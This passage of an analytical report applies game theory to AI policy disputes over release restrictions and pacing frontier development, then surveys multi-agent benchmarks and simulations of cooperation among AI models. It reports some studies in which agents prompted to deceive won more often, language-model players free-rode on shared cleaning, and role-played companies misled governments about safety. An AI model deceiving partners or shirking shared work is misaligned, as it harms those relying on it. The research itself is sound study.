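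Under both readings, the regulator and the firm have different problems. This is only one dispute, and it might be closer to the symmetric game if the regulator gained power or money from every restriction. But the case matches the example that Cobben and colleagues chose, and none of their six games fits it.

### What the release table hides

The government's "restrict" column combines blocks based on tests and known standards with blocks that lack them, and Anthropic may rank the two very differently. Two days before Commerce acted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for binding rules under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic would probably accept the first kind of block but not the second. The table would need a third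 column to represent that preference. It currently ranks any restriction after an open release as the developer's worst outcome, which would imply that Amodei had asked for what Anthropic wanted least.

The game also leaves out the courts, which could change the developer's best choice. A Harvard Law Review blog essay questions whether export-control law gave Commerce the power it used, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system without a basis in statute. Suppose that after an open release a court would lift the restriction with probability c, giving the developer 4 instead of 1. An open release would then be worth 1 + 3c to a developer that expected a restriction, compared with 3 for a limited release that the government left alone. The developer should release openly if c is above two thirds. This calculation ignores the time a lawsuit takes, which could easily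 have exceeded 19 days.

The Institute for Law & AI adds that the government seems to have been caught by surprise and that the company got no due process. Neither side clearly knew what the other would do, which supports using the simultaneous table in Anthropic's case. OpenAI, two weeks later, had seen how the government might respond, so one table cannot cover both companies, even if their preferences were identical.

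The table can still help explain why a developer would accept a limit that no law requires. If the developer expects the government to restrict only an open release, a voluntary framework can work much like a mandatory one.

The same table is misleading about whether the two sides can reach a stable arrangement. None of its four cells is stable, but a limited release followed by no restriction becomes stable once the developer knows how the government will respond. An AI model that picked "open release" from the table might pick "limited release" after reading OpenAI's side of the story, even if its attitude to regulators had not changed.

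### The dispute over pacing development

In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing their industry down in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter did not demand an immediate slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day.

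In September, Amodei went further and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it was voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

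On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the labs and a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes what the other leaders wanted that week. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft saw "no path forward without regulation".

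David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He thinks the fixed costs, which big labs can absorb, are too high for the many businesses with small custom models.

### Two tables for pacing

Supporters might describe two labs that each decide whether to observe the waiting period.

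| | B waits | B doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A doesn't wait** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game named in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The public statements support only part of the ranking. The letter's signatories said that competitive pressure kept any one lab from slowing alone, which suggests P > S. Altman said that pacing was in everyone's interest, which suggests R > P. Neither statement is evidence of whether a lab would race if its rival slowed, which may depend on how dangerous the lab thinks racing is. If it wouldn't, the game is a Stag Hunt.

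The two games call for different remedies. In a Stag Hunt, it might be enough for evaluators to confirm that the other lab is waiting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a lab would still cheat after the evaluators had reassured it, so it would also need to face a penalty. Amodei asks for both evaluators and a legal mandate, so the proposal doesn't show which game Amodei has in mind.

Sacks's objection leads to a different pair of players, a big lab and a small one.

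| | Small lab follows the rules | Small lab doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Big lab follows the rules** | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Big lab doesn't** | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

On this reading, the big lab's favourite outcome is for both labs to follow the rules, because compliance burdens its competitor more. A compliance bill of $10 million would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab with $10 billion in revenue, and half for one with $20 million. Ignoring the rules is the small lab's dominant strategy, so without a law the big lab ignores them too. A law would raise the big lab's payoff from 2 to 4 and lower the small lab's from 3 to 2.

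The difference also affects how a tester would score a model. If we treat the ranks as amounts and add them, the total is highest, at 6, when both labs follow the rules. A benchmark that rewarded the socially optimal outcome would therefore give the highest score to the result that Sacks considers an abuse of regulation.

In both tables, nobody slows down without a law and at least one big lab asks for one, so a lab's support for regulation does little to show which table is right. The details of the proposal are more informative. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would have reason to seek the opposite. Staff at smaller venture-backed labs also signed the July letter.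 This is weak evidence against the small lab's ranking, because employees don't speak for their employers and the letter asked for tools rather than rules.

A rule could still help the leading company. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. In the equilibrium with restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader pauses at a certain distance ahead of safety research while the follower races to catch up, so the leader can lose its advantage by showing restraint. If every lab had to wait equally long after each new model, the leader would be more likely to keep its lead. The effect of a law could therefore depend on whether the wait applied to all new models or only to those that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own waiting period does. Both tables use the same "wait" for either version.

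### Who is missing, and what "pacing" means

The letter was addressed to the US government, which appears in neither table. The labs could agree between themselves to wait, but Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law limits agreements between rivals. An analyst who gives two AI models only the options "wait" and "don't wait" leaves out what the signatories did, which was to ask the government to change the game.

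The two-lab game also leaves out China. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first, so two American labs could have good reason to wait 60 days and equally good reason not to wait three years. The choices of parties outside the game can change it, as they can with a safety standard that needs several adopters.

"Pacing" also covers proposals that have little in common. Amodei wants time between models, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab could meet either requirement and break the other. All the leaders would choose "pace" in the matrix, so the game leaves out the bargaining they would still have to do over what pacing requires.

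Some critics think "wait" is too generous a word. The statistician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the second figure to 85 after reading the November essay. On this view, both labs could choose "wait" and still end in catastrophe, because the table doesn't include the option of stopping.

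### Going first

In both tables, the labs also choose simultaneously, although Amodei's strategy depends on going first. In a Stag Hunt, a lab that saw its rival waiting would wait too, so one lab could bring about the best outcome by being the first to wait. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival would take advantage of the lab that waited.

Amodei expects an early move to change the payoffs. In the "Race to the Top", recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then become interested in it. Suppose a lab that waits alone takes recruits worth 1.5 from its rival. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, S would rise from 1 to 2.5 and T would fall from 4 to 2.5, making waiting the dominant strategy.

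The evidence for an effect that large comes mainly from Amodei's own account. He also concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason for doubt, because Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices.

There was plenty of talk in this dispute, but public support for pacing is easy to give and would suit a lab that intended to race. VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after the first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Rivals could learn more from inspections than from statements. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Evaluators inside the labs could speed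 up that response if they were allowed to report what they saw.

The supporters' table does explain why companies that say they want to slow down would ask for a law rather than rely on one another. Each fears waiting alone, and a voluntary accord doesn't remove that fear.

Both tables wrongly predict that no lab will slow down without a law, and neither allows for partial restraint. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The 14-day wait is between 16% and 23% of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. During the delay in training, the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, so some restraint may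 have been worthwhile for Anthropic whatever its rivals did.

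## Richer test formats and what each preserves

The payoff tables for the release and pacing disputes are based on an analyst's guess about how the parties rank the outcomes. Researchers can instead build a simulated world, let players act in it many times, and calculate the payoffs from the results. These simulations keep more of a conflict than a matrix game does, but they cost more to run and their results are harder to compare.

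### Computing the table from play

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) objected in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that matrix games treat cooperation as a single act, when in real life it usually takes a long series of actions. They instead classified policies as cooperative or defecting, where a policy is a player's rule for choosing actions from what it sees. A simulated world is a sequential social dilemma if the payoffs to these policies satisfy R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S.

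In Gathering, a game designed by Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples that grow back after a while. Each can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target for some time. Firing earns nothing in itself, but the player who remains can take all the apples. No single shot amounts to defection, so Leibo and colleagues measured how often each policy fires. They call a policy cooperative if its firing rate is below one threshold, defecting if it is above a second threshold, and neither if it is in between.

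To illustrate the procedure with invented numbers, suppose a researcher has three policies. Gentle fires 2 times per 100 steps, Guarded fires 10 times (mostly in reply to an attack), and Fierce fires 30 times. The researcher runs each pairing many times and averages the apples the first player collects.

| First player | Against Gentle | Against Guarded | Against Fierce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 50 | 50 | 20 |
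| Guarded | 50 | 50 | 36 |
| Fierce | 60 | 36 | 30 |

With thresholds of 5 and 20 shots, Gentle is cooperative, Fierce is defecting and Guarded is neither. The payoffs T = 60, R = 50, P = 30 and S = 20 make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the researcher raises the first threshold to 15, Guarded also counts as cooperative. When the two cooperative policies appear equally often, T falls to (60 + 36)/2 = 48 and S rises to (20 + 36)/2 = 28, while R and P stay the same. The game is now a Stag Hunt, although the apples, the beam and the policies have not changed.

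Leibo and colleagues derive the payoff table from players' behaviour, whereas an analyst normally writes down the table first and then asks how players will behave. The researcher no longer has to guess the payoffs but still has to decide what counts as cooperation, a difficulty Jervis had with the term in world politics.

Even a correct payoff table leaves out how hard each choice is to carry out, as a second game, Wolfpack, shows. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and they earn more if both are close when one of them catches it. Both Wolfpack and Gathering can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma table, but when Leibo and colleagues gave the players larger neural networks, the players defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The larger networks helped with the policy that was harder to learn in each game, which was hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting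 together rather than alone in Wolfpack.

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. A player got 25 for reaching the stag with its partner, 2 for reaching a plant and −1 for reaching the stag alone. With those payoffs, a player should hunt if its partner is more than about 12% likely to hunt. In five of eight versions of the grid, the players learned to hunt together at least some of the time. In the other three, they almost always went for plants.

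Yasir and colleagues attribute this to complexity, because the versions differed in how much was random. The kind of randomness seems to matter more than the amount. Players did well when they and the stag started in random places but the stag moved towards them, and badly when only the stag's movements were random. A wandering stag is probably harder for players to reach at the same moment.

### Measuring what a reduction loses

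The general method is empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. Researchers choose a few strategies, run them against one another in a simulator, and put the average payoffs in a table. They solve the table like any other game, look for a new strategy that would do better against the solution, add it to the table, and repeat.

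The method suits AI systems whose payoffs nobody can know in advance. *Game of Phones* (2026) derives a payoff table from simulated conversations between a phone scammer and a scam-baiter, who tries to waste the scammer's time. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) derives one for programs that repeatedly set prices, and *CoopEval* includes tables in which each player chooses an AI model to play for it.

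Wellman and colleagues use regret to measure how far a set of choices is from equilibrium. A player's regret is the most it could gain by changing only its own strategy:

regret of player i = (best payoff i could get against the others' strategies) − (payoff i gets now).

Regret can also show what a small table leaves out. In the invented example, two Fierce players have no regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, because a player that switched to Gentle would drop from 30 apples to 20. With all three policies available, a player could switch to Guarded and get 36, so the regret is 6. Two Guarded players have no regret. The smaller table therefore predicts a fight, even though peace can be stable when Guarded is available.

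The same check shows the weakness in the whole-race table for Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. At a maximum risk of 60%, two companies that always choose Safe have no regret in that table, but in a nine-round race their regret is at least 44 if a company can also choose Unsafe just once.

A tester could also measure transfer by giving AI models the payoff table derived from the simulation, having the same models play in the full simulation, and comparing their choices. If the models cooperated in one and not the other, a bad guess about the payoffs could not explain the difference, because the payoffs came from the simulation, but strategies missing from the table could.

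The derived payoffs are estimates, so the table also needs enough simulation runs to make them accurate. In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019) proved that with enough data, equilibria of the simulation are very likely to be approximate equilibria of the derived game. If every estimate is within ε of the true payoff, a player at an equilibrium of one game can gain at most 2ε by switching strategies in the other, because the player's current payoff and its best alternative can each be off by ε.

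That precision requires many simulation runs. Suppose payoffs in a two-by-two game range from 0 to 100. Hoeffding's bound, one of the statistical tools they use, requires about 1,150 runs of each cell to be 95% sure that all eight payoffs are within 5 of the truth, and about 29,000 runs to be within 1. In tests, their algorithms were accurate more often than the theory guaranteed. But the guarantee covers only the strategies in the table, and it doesn't account for errors in the simulator itself.

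Listing every combination of strategies becomes difficult with many players because the number grows quickly. Three players with three strategies each have 3³ = 27 combinations, or 10 if the players are interchangeable. One remedy is to treat all the other players as a single opponent, so that a player's payoff against a strategy is what it would get if all the others chose that strategy.

For the public good that four labs could fund, assuming that the other three labs always act alike works better than taking a pairwise slice. The payoffs are then T = 1.2, R = 0.6, P = 0 and S = −0.6. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the full game, whereas the pairwise slice was a Deadlock.

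Merging the labs works less well for the safety standard that needs three of the five labs to adopt it. The payoffs become T = 6, R = 4, P = 0 and S = −2, which is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to adopt. The full game's equilibria with exactly three adopters disappear because merged labs cannot make different choices. In general, this reduction keeps the equilibria in which everyone makes the same choice and can lose the rest.

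Wellman and colleagues report that reductions to four or six players caused little error in models of financial markets with up to 216 traders. They also warn that the error can be arbitrarily large, so researchers have to check the reduced game's solution by measuring its regret in the full game.

### Shared resources and hidden rules

Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds from Google DeepMind, extended sequential social dilemmas to larger groups. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt two of these worlds for language models and hid some of the rules. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough, and cleaning the river earns nothing. In OpenHarvest, picked apples grow back faster if other apples remain nearby. Players have to discover which tools clear which waste, or which apples are worth most, and there are tens of millions of possible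 sets of rules.

Each team had five players, who saw only their surroundings and could not communicate. They played five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules, and carried notes from one trial to the next. The eight models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

For nearly every model, when all five players were copies of it, they shared the cleaning less evenly over time. Guo and colleagues measured this by the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is player i's share of the cleaning. If one player clears 60% of the waste and the other four clear 10% each, the effective number is 1/(0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5. Some players wrote in their notes that they could rely on others to clean.

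No team kept the orchard in OpenHarvest alive for a whole trial. Claude Opus 5.5 did best by waiting for apples to regrow, but its orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all its players concluded that the others would take any apples they left.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models on one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two other models almost stopped. Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies, but the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. In OpenHarvest, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard died as quickly as it had with teams of the other models.

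The river resembles Schelling's lighthouse, which a few can pay for, and the orchard resembles the whaling limit, which fails if too many hold out. A tester who had seen only teams of copies would have predicted Claude Opus 5.5's behavior fairly well at the river but badly in the orchard. A one-round game would not have shown the change of partners or the change over time.

The format also has drawbacks. A player may fail to clean because it has not worked out how to use the tools, and Guo and colleagues think this explains why Qwen3.5-4B, unlike the other models, shared the cleaning more evenly in later trials. A full test of one model in OpenCleanup takes up to 5 × 400 × 5 × 3 = 30,000 queries and covers only three sets of rules, while GT-HarmBench covers 1,535 scenarios with 3,070 queries.

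*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares such different games by estimating the smallest exchange of rewards that would make selfish players do what is best for the group. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, each player would have to give the other a third of whatever it earned. Defecting against a cooperator would then yield 4 × ⅔ + 1 × ⅓ = 3, the same as cooperating. The paper also applies the method to three Melting Pot worlds, so a researcher could compare a simulated conflict with its matrix version by the share of rewards players would have to exchange in each.

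### Deals among many parties

A deal between two parties can change what the others are willing to sign. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) test this in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, using games in which pairs of players take turns making deals. Each deal is a set of commitments that nobody can later withdraw. Commitments advance particular goals, which each player may like or dislike, and players receive payoffs only at the end. Some goals affect payoffs even when partly achieved, while others have no effect until every commitment they require is in place.

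Most of the games came from a generator that can vary the number of players and how far their interests conflict. Benac and colleagues also built five larger games from position papers, which are the "real" data in the title. These papers came from an exercise in which participants played countries at climate talks, and GPT-5.2 turned the papers into goals and commitments.

The negotiators were algorithms rather than language models. Three of them differed only in how they valued an unfinished set of deals. The table gives the players' combined gain over not negotiating. In the three generated groups, the players had strongly opposed interests.

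| How the algorithm values unfinished deals | Mixed goals | Mostly harmful goals, with traps | Mostly beneficial goals | Climate exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if talks stopped now | 14.5 | −12.8 | 46.9 | 18.9 |
| Expects to reach good goals anyway, so avoids new risks | −14.5 | 11.6 | −260.5 | −82.7 |
| Expects others to carry out credible threats | −34.1 | −196.6 | 53.7 | 26.6 |

No algorithm was best in every kind of game. The margins of error for the first and third overlapped in the climate games, so their order there is uncertain. A tester who tried only one kind of game could easily mistake an algorithm's fit to that game for general negotiating skill.

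The benchmark includes the order of deals and the choice of partners, which a payoff table leaves out. But in the version Benac and colleagues tested, every player knew what all the others wanted, which removes the bluffing that Fearon considered central to bargaining. The combined gain also doesn't show who lost out to produce it.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) restores secrecy. Four players fight over 12 territories in a game modelled on Risk. Each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions and sees only its own territories and those next to them. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with a rival. Players can lie, and nothing enforces their deals.

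Forty people won 41.5% of the 82 games they played, each against three AI opponents. From the same starting positions, agents drawn from six models won 22.0% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%. People promised troops to a rival 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 for the average agent. They kept 65% of their agreements and the average agent kept 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 78%.

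O'Neill and colleagues then changed what one agent could do or how its prompt told it to play, using 162 starting positions.

| Change to the agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| One negotiating partner only | 16.7% |
| Bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Seek more support from rivals | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one for a single partner. Talk matters in this game, although it isn't binding and all the players want to win.

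The results for deception need more careful interpretation. Only one player can win, so every alliance must end, but two labs that agree to wait before training a new model could both gain from keeping the agreement for years. An agent that breaks its promises in a conquest game may be playing by the rules as it understands them, so its betrayals are weak evidence of how it would treat a business partner.

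### Scenarios in ordinary language

In Concordia, a platform for simulations run by language models, players can describe what they want to do rather than choose from a list, and a game master decides what happens. This lets players invent options, which even a large payoff table does not allow.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest with 25 teams. The teams wrote code that guided the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, through five kinds of situation. Workers decided whether to strike, merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show talked before playing rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

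The final test used 14 scenarios the teams had not seen. In some, copies of an agent made up most of the group, and in others a single copy joined a group of strangers. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), agents averaged 0.43. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" agent the organisers used for comparison.

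Gemma 2 9B is far behind current models, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The contest is more useful as a warning about testing. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their code to those scenarios. A developer could do the same with a published set of matrix games. Hidden scenarios reduce this problem, but the organisers still decided in advance which behaviour was cooperative.

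### Experts who act out an AI race

Human role-play also removes the limits imposed by software. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play two governments and two technology companies that are developing increasingly powerful AI. On each turn, a team divides its research effort and takes up to two policy actions, which it invents itself and can keep secret. The teams act at the same time, and a human facilitator decides the results.

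*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Blocs usually formed along national lines, and cyber-espionage was widespread. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, and even then deception was common. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI.

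These patterns include several things that the two-lab pacing table omits, such as theft, war and governments that take control of companies. As evidence of how often such things would happen, they are weak:

- The three facilitators helped to design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. A facilitator who thinks that races end in war can make that happen in the game.
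- Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper relies heavily on their recollections.
- Most players came from groups interested in AI strategy and risk, so they may have shared assumptions about how a race would go.
- One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which gives the designers a reason to include them.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. One advantage of Green's research, in which role-players forecast real conflicts better than game theorists did, is that Green could compare the players' decisions with what had happened. Nobody can yet make that comparison for a race to the most advanced AI. A 2023 revision of *Intelligence Rising* added a set of AI policies for players to pursue, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave out the games played with that version.

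The exercise is better for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. If a team responds to a rival's lead by stealing its model, an analyst learns from that one game, no matter who ran it, that "pause" and "continue" were not the only options.

### Errors that realism can hide

Every added feature gives the designer another chance to make a mistake. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, found a serious one in their own study. They meant to create a commons problem, so they put 540 AI agents in groups of four and told them that they shared a stock of materials that would regrow. But the software granted every request in full, even when the stock was empty, and then restored the stock to 30 units. The simulation contained no dilemma because no agent could harm another.

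In one condition, an agent started with a reserve of 50 and paid 20 in each of eight periods. To survive, it had to take at least (160 − 50)/8 = 13.75 per period. Of the 60 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents in that condition, 13 took slightly less than this and went bankrupt. Agents using the two other models went bankrupt at similar rates. The agents apparently held back to protect a resource that could not collapse.

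Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the story in the prompt instead of the payoffs in the software. That may be right, but the agents could not have known at the start that the story was false. Bad arithmetic could also explain the bankruptcies. Downes and colleagues accept that their study cannot separate these explanations.

A simulation can also reproduce a pattern without showing what causes it. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) draw this distinction in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, using the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers but not in the way people do. A simulation could likewise match how often rival firms break agreements but wrongly predict what would happen if inspectors arrived.

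This objection is a good reason to distrust a single elaborate simulation, but it doesn't favour matrix games in general. A table also contains its designer's assumptions, and GPT-5.1 chose the ones in GT-HarmBench from short descriptions. A table does have the advantage that anyone can read and dispute all four cells, whereas a mistake in a simulator may be hard to find in the code.

Researchers can get some of that advantage back by deriving a payoff table before they test any models. Downes and colleagues could have run scripted greedy and restrained players and seen that neither affected the other's payoff. Guo and colleagues did this kind of check when they used Schelling's diagrams to confirm that their two worlds contained dilemmas. It also helps to add less to the matrix game. The collective-risk game adds players, amounts and rounds, but its payoffs still fit in a few lines.

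The table below compares the formats as researchers have used them so far.

| Format | Parties | Graded actions | Repetition | Uncertainty | Communication | Ease of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Usually two | No | No | None about the payoffs | None | High: every model can face the same table |
| Gathering and Wolfpack | Two | Yes, as policies | Many steps | Limited view | None | Medium: depends on training and thresholds |
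| OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest | Five | Yes, as policies | Many steps and five trials | Hidden rules, limited view | None | Medium: same software, but few runs |
| Negotiation with binding commitments | Ten in the generated games | Many yes-or-no commitments | A series of deals | None about preferences | Formal offers | Medium: only under the same negotiating rules |
| *Cooperate to Compete* | Four | Yes, in troops | Many turns | Secret goals, limited view | Private messages that bind no one | Medium: results depend on the opponents |
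| Concordia | Varies | Open-ended | In many scenarios | Unfamiliar settings and partners | Free conversation | Fairly low: depends on the game master |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Usually four teams | Open-ended | Many turns | Secret actions, unknown technology | Free conversation | Low: each group and facilitator differs |
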